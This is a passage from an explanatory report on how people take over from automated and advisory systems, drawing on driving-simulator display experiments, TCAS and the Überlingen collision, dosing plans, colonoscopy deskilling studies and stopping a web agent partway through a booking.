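In the remaining programme, participants guided a convoy with help from software called RoboLeader, which sometimes recommended a change of route. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw a reason such as "dense fog ahead", and a third saw both the reason and how old the information was. Seeing the reason made people less complacent and improved their choice of route. Adding the information's age removed the benefit, leaving participants about as complacent as those given no reason. The age was arguably relevant, since fog reported an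 hour ago may have cleared, but people may have found it hard to interpret.

In a second RoboLeader experiment, participants already had information about both routes. Giving them reasons as well didn't help anyone much, and it seemed to worsen performance among people prone to complacency. An explanation is probably most useful when it contains information the person can't easily get otherwise.

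### What the reviews find

Reviews broadly favour transparency, but they disagree about how strong the evidence is. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, includes a systematic review of 17 experiments. Transparency tended to improve situation awareness and performance, without adding workload when people supervised a machine or responded to its proposals. The results varied with the task and with how well designers had fitted the extra information into the main display. In van de Merwe's own work on avoiding collisions between ships, transparency affected awareness and performance but not workload.

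Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi statistically combined the results of ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Ten studies of different machines and tasks may be too few to detect a modest average benefit, or transparency may help with only some tasks, so the result does not show that it has no effect.

Transparency can also make people more inclined to agree with a machine. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) reports an experiment in which 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions, with recommendations that were right 75% of the time. More information about the reasoning led to more accurate and faster decisions, lower reported workload and higher trust. A label showing whether the system was "somewhat" or "highly" confident had no overall benefit. People questioned the less confident recommendations more, but they also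 rejected more of the correct ones.

Some earlier related experiments found that the improvement came more from people accepting correct advice than from rejecting errors, and one found that people rejected fewer errors. In a hypothetical set of 100 recommendations, 75 are right. Without seeing reasons, people accept 60 of the right ones and reject 15 of the 25 wrong ones, making 75 good decisions. With reasons, they accept 70 and reject 12, making 82 good decisions but missing 13 errors instead of 10. Errors matter most to someone who may have to take over, so an overall accuracy score can be misleading.

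Some of the information can come before the task starts. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) told people in advance which features of a ship-collision task an imperfect aid used for its recommendations. People followed the aid more and performed better. A driver could likewise learn in advance which hazards a car tends to miss, without the information taking up space on the windscreen.

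### Six silent failures on a windscreen

A silent failure is the hardest test of an intent display. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 48 drivers in a moving simulator. Their average age was 27.5, and all had at least two years' driving experience and were familiar with driver-assistance systems.

Each driver used one of four displays:

- The baseline display added nothing to the road scene.
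- The object display drew boxes around whatever the car had detected: blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights.
- The path display drew a green line showing where the car planned to go in the next 3 to 5 seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping margin.
- The combined display showed the boxes and the path together.

Half the drivers drove in daylight and half at night, with six in each combination of display and lighting. After a practice drive with one silent failure, each driver met six more. The hazard was visible from the start in three of these (for example, a pedestrian crossing against a red light) and hidden at first in the other three (for example, a pedestrian behind a parked vehicle). Depending on the display, drivers could see during a failure that the hazard had no box, that the path ran into it, or both. The car never issued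 a takeover request.

Turning the wheel more than 10 degrees or pressing the brake more than 10% of the way counted as a takeover. The simulator then paused, and the driver rated their situation awareness, their trust in the system and how safe they had felt. Wang and colleagues summarize takeovers for 218 of the 288 possible events. Drivers took over successfully in 186 and did not take over in the other 32.

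The table compares each display with the baseline. The last two columns come from a *path analysis*, a statistical model that splits an effect into the part that acts through another variable, here situation awareness, and the remainder. Both columns use the model's own scale, on which positive numbers mean more successful takeovers.

| Display | Situation awareness | Trust | Effect on success through awareness | Remaining effect on success |
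|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | +0.61 | No significant change | +0.43 | +0.01 |
| Path | No significant change | +15.5 | +0.33 | −0.34 |
| Both | No significant change | +20.8 | +0.21 | −0.02 |

The awareness scores ranged from 2.3 to 7 and averaged 5.2, so marking objects improved awareness modestly. The trust scores ranged from 0 to 91 and averaged 45.7, so the path raised trust considerably. The type of display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers took over. Wang and colleagues concluded that the displays helped by improving situation awareness, which made a successful takeover more likely.

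That conclusion is plausible but uncertain. Drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had taken over. Someone who had just failed to react to a pedestrian would naturally give a low rating, so the outcome may partly explain the awareness score instead of the other way round. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings. Their regressions, which they call exploratory, found no significant gain in awareness from showing the path, whereas their path analysis did.

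The estimates of the path display's apparent benefit through awareness (+0.33) and its remaining effect (−0.34) also almost cancel out. The remaining effect is very uncertain and could easily be zero or positive. With only twelve drivers per display, the experiment had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so it can't rule out a useful benefit or a harmful effect.

The conditions outside the car mattered much more. The odds of a successful takeover at night were about one-fifteenth of those in daylight, and the odds were about nine times as high for visible hazards as for hidden ones. Drivers' awareness was 0.25 points lower at night, although Wang and colleagues suggest in their discussion that drivers were more aware then because they were more vigilant.

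The simulator paused at the first deliberate input, so the experiment did not measure how people drove afterwards. On average, they took over with only 1.1 seconds to spare. A car at 50 km/h travels about 15 metres in that time, and needs about 16 metres to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s². So some takeovers counted as successful might still have ended in a collision, although a driver could also steer away or brake harder.

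### More trust in a system that is failing

Drivers who saw the planned path reported more trust in a car that had just failed to detect a hazard. Chen and colleagues wanted transparency to help people trust a machine as much as its reliability deserved, and had not expected it to raise trust in general. The drivers' response therefore seems wrong, because someone who learns that a machine is unreliable should trust it less.

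A more favourable explanation is that drivers were partly trusting their own ability to catch the car's errors. A driver who can see from the display that the car is about to hit a pedestrian may reasonably feel safer than one who has to guess. But the path display did not clearly help drivers catch more errors, so the experiment gives little reason to think the extra trust was deserved. If drivers then watch the road less over the following months, they will also stop comparing the line with the road, and that comparison is what makes the display useful.

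*Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026) describes an experiment by Helldin and colleagues in which drivers who saw the automation's uncertainty displayed as bars trusted the car less and took control sooner. In another experiment, a simple face-like or human-like symbol for uncertainty raised both awareness and trust. For a Level 2 car, the result with the bars seems better, but a manufacturer that judged displays by customers' trust might reject the safer one.

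Jung, Labriola and Baek (2023), in *Projecting the planned trajectory of a Level-2 automated vehicle in the windshield*, studied takeovers in silent failures. Wang and colleagues report that the projected path improved drivers' responses. *Walking the Line*, an abstract from Jung's research group, describes a simpler design than Wang's. Participants monitored an automated car with or without the planned route shown on the windscreen.

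Another simulator experiment compared two ways of showing the car's plan. One display constantly marked where the car would be in its lane 1, 2 and 3 seconds ahead, and the other showed an arrow only when the plan changed. After about 20 minutes, the car failed to detect an object in its way. With the constant display, 19 of 21 drivers avoided the object, compared with 13 of 23 with the arrow. Drivers with the constant display also took hold of the wheel earlier, on average 4.0 seconds before impact, compared with 2.2 seconds for those with the arrow.

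Those drivers met one failure after a long period in which everything had worked. Wang's drivers practised a silent failure and then met six in one drive, so even those with the baseline display had good reason to be suspicious. Showing the path may therefore have made less difference. Failures are much rarer on real roads, so the single-failure experiment is more realistic in this respect. But its drivers had used the display for only 20 minutes, so it can't show whether they would still check the markers after a year.

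### Clutter, changing plans and mistaken plans

Adding information to a display can make it worse. In Wang's experiment, drivers who saw both boxes and a path reported lower awareness than those who saw only the boxes. The 2026 paper on visualizations cites an experiment in which showing the car's planned path raised trust, while showing the predicted paths of other road users increased mental load.

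Clutter is a particular problem when the important cue is something missing. The mistake is fairly obvious when a driver sees one pedestrian and no box, but on a busy street with twelve boxes, the driver has to notice the thirteenth object that should have one. Automatically hiding less important information does not fully solve the problem. The FAA's guidance on cockpit equipment, *Installed Systems and Equipment for Use by the Flightcrew* (2013), warns that this may remove something the crew needs.

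A display can also be accurate when the driver looks at it and wrong a moment later, because an automated car keeps recalculating its plan. Suppose the plan has a 95% chance of surviving each second. The chance that it is still the same after five seconds is 0.95⁵, or about 77%. A driver who sees the line go safely around a cyclist and looks away may miss the change. Smoothing the line would make it less distracting but would also delay the news that the plan had changed. Designers could draw the part that the car is unlikely to change as a solid line and the rest as a dashed one, but only if the software can estimate which part is which. (AI agents that state a plan before starting work raise a similar problem.)

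The most serious difficulty is that the plan may be based on a mistaken picture of the road, in which case a display can show the plan accurately and still mislead the driver. If the car has failed to detect a pedestrian, a line projected over the real road lets the driver see that the planned path runs through that person. But when the car draws the line on a screen, over its own reconstruction of the scene, the pedestrian is missing and the path looks clear. Drivers can then find the error only by comparing the screen with the road, which requires them to keep looking away from the road.

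A correct box shows only that the software has detected an object. The software may still predict the object's movement wrongly or brake too late. Wang's experiment did not include failures in the car's control of its brakes or steering. During one, the boxes and the path could both look right until the car failed to follow the path.

### What US law requires in a cockpit

US law requires airliner cockpit equipment to behave predictably. The rule, 14 CFR 25.1302, has been in force since 2013, and Europe has a closely matching one. eCFR's *Installed systems and equipment for use by the flightcrew* requires manufacturers to show that trained crew members can safely perform all the tasks associated with the equipment. Any equipment behaviour that matters to those tasks must be "predictable and unambiguous", and the crew must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. The equipment must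 also help them manage the errors they can reasonably be expected to make.

Predictable does not mean that pilots have to understand the software. The FAA says they need enough information to know what the system will do in foreseeable circumstances, but not all of its internal logic. Its guidance, which manufacturers may replace with another approved method, recommends that displays show:

- what the crew has entered
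- the system's present state or mode ("What is it doing?")
- the actions it is taking to reach or hold a desired state ("What is it trying to do?")
- the future states it has scheduled ("What is it going to do next?")
- transitions between states.

These are close to the questions Wiener recorded from pilots in the 1980s. The guidance also says a system must inform the crew when it nears its operating limit.

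The rule sets no pass mark, such as the proportion of pilots who must predict the next action correctly. For a new way of managing displays, the FAA does not accept analysis alone and recommends simulation or flight tests of typical situations. In a simulator test, a manufacturer could stop the simulation before a mode change and ask trained pilots what will happen next, much as Sarter and Woods did. Their results suggest that some equipment in service at the time would have done badly.

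The FAA does not apply the predictability requirement to systems that run automatically with little or no crew involvement, such as yaw dampers, which reduce unwanted side-to-side swinging of the nose. This exemption is sensible for functions pilots never need to think about, but it leaves an important gap. MCAS also ran automatically, and pilots had to deal with it urgently when it failed.

When the requirement does cover a system, its manufacturer has to explain how the crew can intervene safely and how it decided that each method suits the task. An off switch may not be enough, as the crash of the Ethiopian 737 MAX showed.

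## Departing from the advice of an advisory system

Someone who takes over from an advisory system stops following its recommendations and chooses the next action themselves. If the last recommendation they followed was part of a longer plan, they are partway through that plan and may not know its remaining steps.

### Leaving a plan after step three

Suppose a navigation app directs the driver of an electric car, showing one step at a time:

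1. Pass the motorway services without charging.
2. Leave the motorway.
3. Take the mountain road.
4. After 8 km, turn off to a village.
5. Charge there.
6. Continue over the pass.

After step three, the driver has 20 km of range left, dislikes the look of the road and stops following the app. The only charger she knows is at the services, now 35 km behind her. If she knows steps four to six, she can drive to the charger just ahead, but otherwise she is likely to run out of power.

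How good a position is depends on who will continue from it. An adviser that rates each step by how the whole plan turns out is relying on the person to finish the plan. Say the mountain route saves 20 minutes compared with charging at the services, but costs an extra two hours if the driver gives up after step three. If the chance that she gives up is *q*, the mountain route is better on average only when

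20(1 − *q*) > 120*q*,

which means that *q* must be below 1/7, or about 14%. For a driver who often ignores the app, the slower route is the better recommendation.

Leaving the plan is also easier before step one, when she can still stop at the services, and after step five, when the battery is full, than in between. A well-designed app would warn her before step one that the next charger is in a village she may not know. If she has already reached the mountain road, she should look at the remaining steps before rejecting them, since she can do so without committing to them.

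### Chess partners who cannot follow the plan

Hamade and colleagues studied a similar problem in *Designing Skill-Compatible AI* (2024), using versions of chess in which a strong program and a weaker one play on the same side. The weaker program has to continue from positions the stronger one created. A strong engine might give up a rook for an attack that wins only if the next five moves are exact. If its partner will miss one of those moves, the sacrifice is a bad move, even though it would be excellent if the engine played all five itself.

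Chess engines built to find near-optimal moves were inadequate partners for weaker engines. Hamade and colleagues developed three ways to build programs that account for a partner's skill. In games shared with a weaker partner, these programs outperformed a state-of-the-art engine based on AlphaZero, although they were weaker at ordinary chess.

This supports the idea that good advice for an expert can be bad advice for someone else. However, the weaker partners were programs, so the experiments don't show how people would have done. Those partners also departed from the plan because they couldn't see it, not because they chose to abandon it, which makes their position somewhat like the driver's.

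### How TCAS coordinates two aircraft

The driver's app could have shown the remaining steps. Sometimes an advisory system can't, because the later steps depend on what someone else does. One example is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which airliners carry as a last defence against mid-air collisions.

TCAS picks up radio signals from other aircraft and estimates when each one will be closest. At normal cruising altitudes, it issues a *traffic advisory* ("Traffic, traffic") about 48 seconds before that point, so that the pilots can look for the other aircraft and prepare. At about 35 seconds, it issues a *resolution advisory*, such as "Climb, climb", which the pilots usually carry out by hand. Two aircraft closing at 710 knots are nearly 7 nautical miles apart when the resolution advisory is issued.

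If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate. Each unit projects what would happen if its own aircraft went up or down, and generally selects a direction that avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude. Once a second, it sends the other aircraft a message ruling out that direction, so if one unit selects down, the other can only select up. If both select the same direction at the same moment, the unit on the aircraft with the higher identification number switches.

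The calculation assumes that the pilots begin to respond within 5 seconds and accelerate at a quarter of *g* until they are climbing or descending at 1,500 feet a minute (25 feet a second). Reaching that rate takes about 3 seconds and 39 feet. The remaining 27 seconds add about 672 feet, so each aircraft climbs or descends about 710 feet before they pass.

The table applies this to two aircraft that start at the same altitude. TCAS advises crew A to descend and crew B to climb.

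| What crew B does | Separation if crew A descends | Separation if crew A stays level |
|---|---|---|
| Climbs, as advised | 1,420 ft | 710 ft |
| Stays level | 710 ft | 0 ft |
| Descends instead | 0 ft | 710 ft |

At these altitudes TCAS aims for at least 600 feet of vertical separation, which one crew can provide alone if the other stays level. But if crew B descends at the same rate as crew A, it cancels the separation crew A's descent would have created. Ignoring the advice is therefore much less dangerous than doing the opposite, provided the other crew follows theirs.

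Responding late also reduces the distance a crew moves by 25 feet for each extra second, so a crew that takes 10 seconds to begin moves only about 585 feet.

If the first advisory is not working, TCAS may call for a faster climb or descent, or reverse the direction. For these later advisories, the calculation allows pilots only 2.5 seconds to respond and assumes a sharper manoeuvre, typically to 2,500 feet a minute. Pilots can't know which advisory will come next, if any, because it depends partly on what the other crew does.

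### Überlingen: two good instructions

Late in the evening of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft and a Tupolev Tu-154 collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board. This account follows *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigation agency.

Both aircraft were at 36,000 feet on paths that crossed at right angles. A controller in Zurich was responsible for keeping them apart but noticed the conflict too late.

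| Seconds before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory. |
| 43 | The controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet. |
| 36 | TCAS advises the 757 to descend and the Tupolev to climb. Both crews begin to descend. |
| 33 | The Tupolev's copilot points out that TCAS says "climb". The instructor replies, "He is guiding us down". |
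| 30 | The Tupolev's pilot pulls back on the control column, and the rate of descent stops increasing. |
| 29 | The controller repeats the instruction to descend. The pilot soon pushes the column forward again. |
| 22 | TCAS advises the 757 to descend faster, and its crew does so. |
| 13 | The 757 crew reports a "TCAS descent". The controller does not hear it. |
| 8 | TCAS advises the Tupolev to climb faster. |
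| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet. |

The BFU found that the first TCAS advisories would have separated the aircraft safely if both crews had followed them, and that the controller's instruction would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not reacted. The Tupolev had lost about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision, so it would have passed well below a 757 that had stayed level. The aircraft collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller.

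The Tupolev crew could not see what TCAS had advised the 757 to do. A pilot who understood the coordination could have worked it out, because "climb" for one aircraft very probably meant "descend" for the other. The crew's navigator said that the other aircraft would pass beneath them, but this did not change the decision. The copilot who twice pointed out the climb advice had no official role on the flight.

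The pilots had reasons to follow the controller, and it would be unfair to call them careless. They had already begun to follow the controller's instruction when TCAS contradicted it. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions. They had attended TCAS training, but the operator's simulators lacked the equipment to practise with it. The TCAS manufacturer's guide called the system a "backup" to air traffic control, which a reader could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority. The BFU listed incomplete and partly contradictory rules among the causes.

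The Tupolev's commander had the other aircraft in sight 56 seconds before the collision, but on a dark night with no horizon for comparison, the crew could not judge its altitude or path well enough to choose a manoeuvre.

### What the controller could not see

The controller had even less information about TCAS than the pilots did, because no system sent him the advisories and he depended on the crews to report them by radio. The 757's report was delayed because the captain was flying alone while his copilot was in the lavatory, and then because the radio channel was busy. The report came 23 seconds after the advisory, and a call from another aircraft on a different frequency drowned out part of it.

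Radar didn't reveal the problem in time either. The controller's screen showed a new image every 12 seconds. The image 20 seconds before the collision put the 757 only 100 feet lower, which was within the normal tolerance. The next one, which showed the descent clearly, came with 8 seconds left. (Elsewhere the BFU suggests that he might have recognised the descent from the earlier image, but it doubts that he could still have prevented the collision by then.)

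By that time he was not looking, because he had seen the Tupolev begin to descend, considered the problem solved and turned to a delayed Airbus he was handling at a neighbouring workstation. He was doing both jobs while his colleague rested, a practice management had tolerated for years. Technicians had also put the radar system into a reduced mode that night, which removed a visual warning that would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision. He did not know it was missing. Controllers in Karlsruhe saw the danger on their own radar and tried eleven times to phone him, but the direct lines were out of service for most of that time.

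The controller's advice was sound given the information he had, but it became dangerous seven seconds later when another adviser contradicted it. He had no way to see the contradiction, and he repeated the instruction.

### Changing the rule and the logic

In October 2002, the BFU recommended that international rules require pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when a controller says otherwise, unless complying is too dangerous. The BFU later added that pilots should never manoeuvre in the opposite direction. HindSight (2008) describes the resulting division of responsibility, under which pilots must comply at once, even against a controller's instruction.

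This is a rare case in which a strict rule to follow the system's advice makes sense. Someone who doubts a system's advice can usually weigh the chance that it is wrong against the harm of wrongly following or wrongly rejecting it, as a driver can when the car brakes for no apparent reason. But a pilot who makes that judgement alone leaves out the other aircraft's crew, who are relying on the decision. Pilots also have very little information that TCAS lacks, except when they can clearly see the other aircraft or know that the manoeuvre would endanger their own.

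The rule doesn't help a crew that follows its advisory while the other crew does not. TCAS could already reverse its advice in 2002, but only if, among other conditions, the aircraft were more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. That condition is hard to meet when the aircraft are descending together. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, simulated the accident with revised logic that engineers had developed before the accident. In the simulation, TCAS issued a reversal that would have separated the aircraft if the 757 crew had followed it.

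MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) describes the evaluation of a revised version of the change, which its proponents put forward in 2004 after observing weaknesses when one aircraft did not follow its advisory. The current version of TCAS includes new reversal logic for this situation, so it can adapt when one crew departs from the advice. The other crew then has only a few seconds to respond to a second, opposite instruction.

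### Trials of showing the advice to controllers

The BFU also recommended sending advisories automatically to the ground. EUROCONTROL had already begun to test this. In November 2003, 30 controllers from ten European centres took part in an experiment that displayed advisories on their screens. According to EUROCONTROL's *RADE-1 Experimental Report* (2009), most of the controllers saw clear operational benefits.

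Later results were less encouraging. Simulations in Langen, Germany, showed the idea was feasible, but SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Display and use of ACAS resolution advisory downlink* (2014) reports no conclusive results on the best procedure, the effect on safety or the design of the display. The simulations could not reproduce authentic advisories, so the researchers collected no quantitative results. Licu (2015), in *Why display TCAS resolution advisories at controller working positions*, wrote that none of the studies had shown convincing benefits.

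A rare event lasting half a minute is very hard to study, so the display may still be useful. Überlingen gives some idea of how. The times of the known radar images suggest that another appeared four seconds after the advisories and three seconds before the controller repeated his instruction. If that image had included the advisories, he might have kept quiet, and the Tupolev's pilot was pulling back on the control column at about that time. But the controller would have had only three seconds to notice an unfamiliar symbol and stop himself from speaking.

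The display would also have shown "climb" beside an aircraft that was descending. A controller who sees the advice still doesn't know whether the crew will follow it, and might be tempted to step in when the rules forbid it.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Air traffic controllers also receive advice, often with more time to consider it. In an earlier project, researchers recorded how controllers resolved conflicts between simulated aircraft, then showed them some of their own solutions as advice from automation. The controllers rejected their own solutions in 25% of cases.

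In *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, Westin, Borst and Hilburn studied why air traffic controllers accept or reject automated advice. Fourteen Swedish controllers and trainees each resolved the same conflict four times, mixed in with other traffic so they would not recognise it. The conflict involved two aircraft on crossing paths at the same altitude, and participants could change only the aircraft's headings and speeds. Two weeks later, they met the conflict again, this time with advice that was either their own earlier solution or a colleague's different but acceptable one. They could accept or reject it.

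One possible explanation for the rejections is that people do not always solve a problem the same way. Westin and colleagues classified the solutions in four ways, for example by which aircraft the participant turned or how many aircraft they dealt with. By at least one of these classifications, ten of the fourteen participants solved the problem the same way all four times, and the others did so three times out of four. Participants were less consistent under stricter definitions. For example, only three always turned the same aircraft to the right.

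Controllers who are somewhat inconsistent could reject advice without any prejudice against machines. If a controller uses a favourite solution three times out of four, advice that copies it will differ a quarter of the time from what the controller would have done. This happens to match the 25% rejection rate but can't fully explain it, because controllers can accept a solution they would not have chosen themselves.

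Another possibility is bias against the source of the advice. Westin and colleagues told five experienced controllers in one session that the advice came from a human controller, and in another that it came from automation. In questionnaires, the controllers viewed the human source more favourably. This is weak evidence at best, because technical problems meant that only four of them provided usable data on most measures.

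A simulation study with nine trainees compared two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed the safe headings for all speeds at once. The trainees thought the fuller display helped them understand why the automation had suggested a solution, but its effect in the simulations was small. *Automation Transparency and Personalized Decision Support*, which also covers nine trainees and two displays, reports that trainees accepted advice in their own style more often, but the difference was not significant.

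The instructions may also have encouraged participants to reject advice. Westin and colleagues told them that the advice would always solve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way, and encouraged them to look for alternatives they preferred. Rejecting safe advice was therefore reasonable. It also carried little risk, because each piece of advice was complete in itself and the controller did not have to abandon a plan halfway. Rejecting advice would be much riskier if the system gave the first of several linked instructions.

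### A dose that depends on the next dose

Treatment advice often comes in sequences. Suppose a program recommends a first dose of 200 mg of a drug and later doses of 100 mg, and the patient's body removes half of the drug between doses. Just before the second dose, 100 mg remains, so another 100 mg brings the amount back to 200 mg. The first dose is larger so that the drug reaches that level sooner.

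A doctor who stops using the program after the first dose and assumes that 200 mg is the regular dose will give too much, because the first dose was right only if the later ones were smaller. The amount in the patient's body after each dose will be 200, 300, 350 and 375 mg, approaching 400 mg, which is twice the program's target.

Doctors know this pattern and call the first dose a *loading dose*, so few would make the mistake with a familiar drug. The mistake would be easier to make if the program had adjusted the doses to one patient's test results and displayed only the next dose. The doctor who takes over needs to know what the patient has already received, what the doses were meant to achieve, and which later change the last dose depended on.

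The program should therefore show the planned course as well as the next dose, even if the later steps will probably change. A provisional plan can mislead a doctor who treats it as fixed, but labeling the plan with the test result that would change it should reduce that risk.

### When the advice is no longer there

Someone who departs from advice also has to be able to do the task unaided. Some of the most direct evidence on whether using AI weakens that ability comes from studies of doctors who perform colonoscopies, examinations of the large bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible polyps on the video during the examination. It recommends where to look but does not plan a sequence of treatment, so these studies are about skill, not about abandoning a plan.

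Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after their clinics introduced it. The main measure was the share of examinations in which the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can develop into cancer. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. That is roughly one fewer patient with a detected adenoma in every 17 examined.

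A drop of this size would matter a great deal to patients, but the study can't establish that AI caused it. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors or patients, and they had no comparison group that never used AI. The patients, the season or the workload may have changed. Once the clinics had AI, the patients examined without it may also have differed from those examined with it. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also urged caution about blaming AI alone.

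A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
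|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's detection rate differed significantly between the first and last periods. In an analysis that allowed for differences between doctors but not between patients, the inexperienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp in the last period were 1.03 times their odds in the first (95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's ratio, adjusted for other factors, was 0.69, below both intervals. However, that estimate also has a wide interval (0.53 to 0.89), so both studies are compatible with a modest loss.

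The Norwegian trial had weaknesses too. Every doctor went through the periods in the same order, so other changes over time could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period. The experienced doctors had not found more polyps with AI, perhaps because they paid little attention to it. If so, they had little reason to lose skill.

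Using AI may even help beginners. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the independent work of six endoscopists and found better quality measures among those who had trained with AI. Six people are too few to separate the effect of the training from differences in talent. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another study, by Okumura and colleagues, also describes a reassuring sign.

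Together, these studies make a large and general loss of skill unlikely, but they don't rule out losses among doctors who rely heavily on AI for years. They also test only one skill, which the doctors kept using because they still had to examine the whole bowel themselves. A doctor following a program's treatment plan might get much less practice, because they could carry out each step without working out what should come next. That doctor would be more like the airline pilots who kept their hand-flying skill but had trouble with the thinking involved.

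### What carries over from machines that act

Some findings about cars and aircraft also apply to advisory systems because they concern what the person knows. Others depend on the vehicle moving and the person having only seconds to act.

| Finding from vehicle takeovers | Does it apply to advice? |
|---|---|
| People inherit the effects of what the machine has already done | Yes, through the steps they have already carried out |
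| A wrong explanation can survive contrary evidence | Probably, although slower tasks leave more time to ask a colleague |
| The best choice depends on the cost of each mistake | Yes, but doing nothing now means declining the advice |
| A jolt can follow disconnection | No, because the person had the controls all along |
| Drivers make a first input after about 2.7 seconds on average | No, since that measures a return to the controls |
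| Startle disrupts the first response | Mainly when the advice is sudden and urgent, as with TCAS |
| People should stabilise first and diagnose later | Only if the present state is safe to hold |

TCAS is more like a car's takeover request than a dosing program, because the pilots have seconds to act and no time to ask for reasons. Rules and training have to establish beforehand when to depart from such advice. With slower advice, a person can usually ask for the rest of the plan, or pause at a step where waiting is harmless.

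More time does not always make a mistake easier to catch. A pilot who turns the wrong way finds out within a minute. In the dosing example, the excess builds up over several doses, and by the time it causes symptoms, the doctor who abandoned the plan may have gone home. The next doctor then takes over from a colleague as well as from the program, so the notes should record at which step the first doctor stopped following the advice, and why.

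## Taking over a task from an AI agent

A language-model assistant that only gives advice produces text, and the user decides whether to act on it. An AI agent may use the same model, but the software around it turns some of the model's text into actions. In a web browser, this works as a loop:

1. The software gives the model the user's request, the steps so far and the current page, as a screenshot, a structured list of its buttons and text boxes, or both.
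2. The model writes the next action, such as clicking "Select" beside a flight.
3. The software carries out the action, sometimes after asking the user.
4. The page changes, and the loop starts again.

A coding agent works in much the same way, except that it edits files and runs commands, then reads the results.

An agent's mistake may already have cost money by the time the user learns of it. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for the difference between what a user asks an agent to do and what it does.

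A user who takes over midway may find open pages, half-completed forms, changed files and messages already sent. Taking over from an agent is usually less urgent than taking over a vehicle, but it can be harder to see the state of things. The agent may have left changes in a browser, an inbox, a bank account and several files, while the screen shows only the latest step.

### A booking stopped midway

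Suppose a user asks an agent to arrange a trip to a conference in Lisbon. She wants a hotel near the venue and a total cost under €700, and she asks the agent to tell her colleague Ana when to expect her. Ten minutes later, she sees the agent filling in a form for a hotel 12 km from the venue and presses stop.

| Item | State when the agent stops | Can she reverse it? | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
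| Flight | Bought for €310, landing on 14 May at 19:10 | Yes, free of charge for 24 hours | The conference starts on 15 May |
| Email to Ana | Sent, with the landing time | No, but she can send a correction | The flight will not change |
| Airport transfer | The agent clicked "Pay €45", and the page is still loading | Unclear | Nobody is meeting her |
| Hotel | Form complete but not submitted | Nothing to reverse yet | 12 km counts as "near" |

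The flight and the email are completed actions, the hotel is pending, and the transfer could be either. If she clicks "Pay" again, she may pay twice, but if she assumes that the payment went through, she may have no car. Her bank account or inbox should show whether it did.

She should check the assumptions before she reverses anything or continues. If the conference actually starts on the morning of 14 May, all four items are wrong, and she can find that out with one look at the conference website. Otherwise she might spend half an hour choosing a better hotel for the wrong nights. She should also find out why the agent chose the distant hotel, which may be the only one left within her budget. (A driver who abandons a navigation app's route partway has the same reason to look at the remaining steps first.)

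Next, she should check the deadlines for reversing the agent's actions. The flight is easy to cancel today but will be expensive to cancel tomorrow. Before cancelling, though, she should look up the price of a replacement, because reversing an action can also do harm.

Even a correct assumption can go out of date while the agent works. *EnvOS* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5 on tasks in which information changed partway through without notice. The agent passed all ten runs in which the final review step showed the current information again, and failed all ten matching runs in which it did not. A person who takes over has the same problem, and should reread the original page instead of relying on the agent's earlier notes.

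### When people step in

In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people each doing 20 web tasks with an agent. The researchers set half the tasks, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for under $2,000, and the participants chose the rest. The agent highlighted each action it proposed, and the user could let it continue, pause it or take control.

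The 400 recordings contain more than 4,200 actions, but it is unclear how many of them the users took. The paper's totals give 1,476 human actions, or 35%, but its averages per task imply only about 500, or 16%.

People stepped in for three main reasons. Sometimes the agent had made a mistake or was repeating a useless action. Sometimes it was going against a preference, often one the user had not stated. For example, people thought to specify a brand of toothpaste only when they saw the agent choosing one. And sometimes the agent had trouble with part of the website, such as a drop-down menu or a test meant to keep out bots. Some users also stopped the agent before it could make a mistake they couldn't undo.

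Guo and colleagues sorted the participants into four groups.

| Group | How often they stepped in | When | How often they handed control back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands-off | Rarely or never | – | – |
| Takeover | Infrequently | Usually late | Low |
| Hands-on | Frequently | Fairly late | Medium |
| Collaborative | Selectively | Earlier | High |

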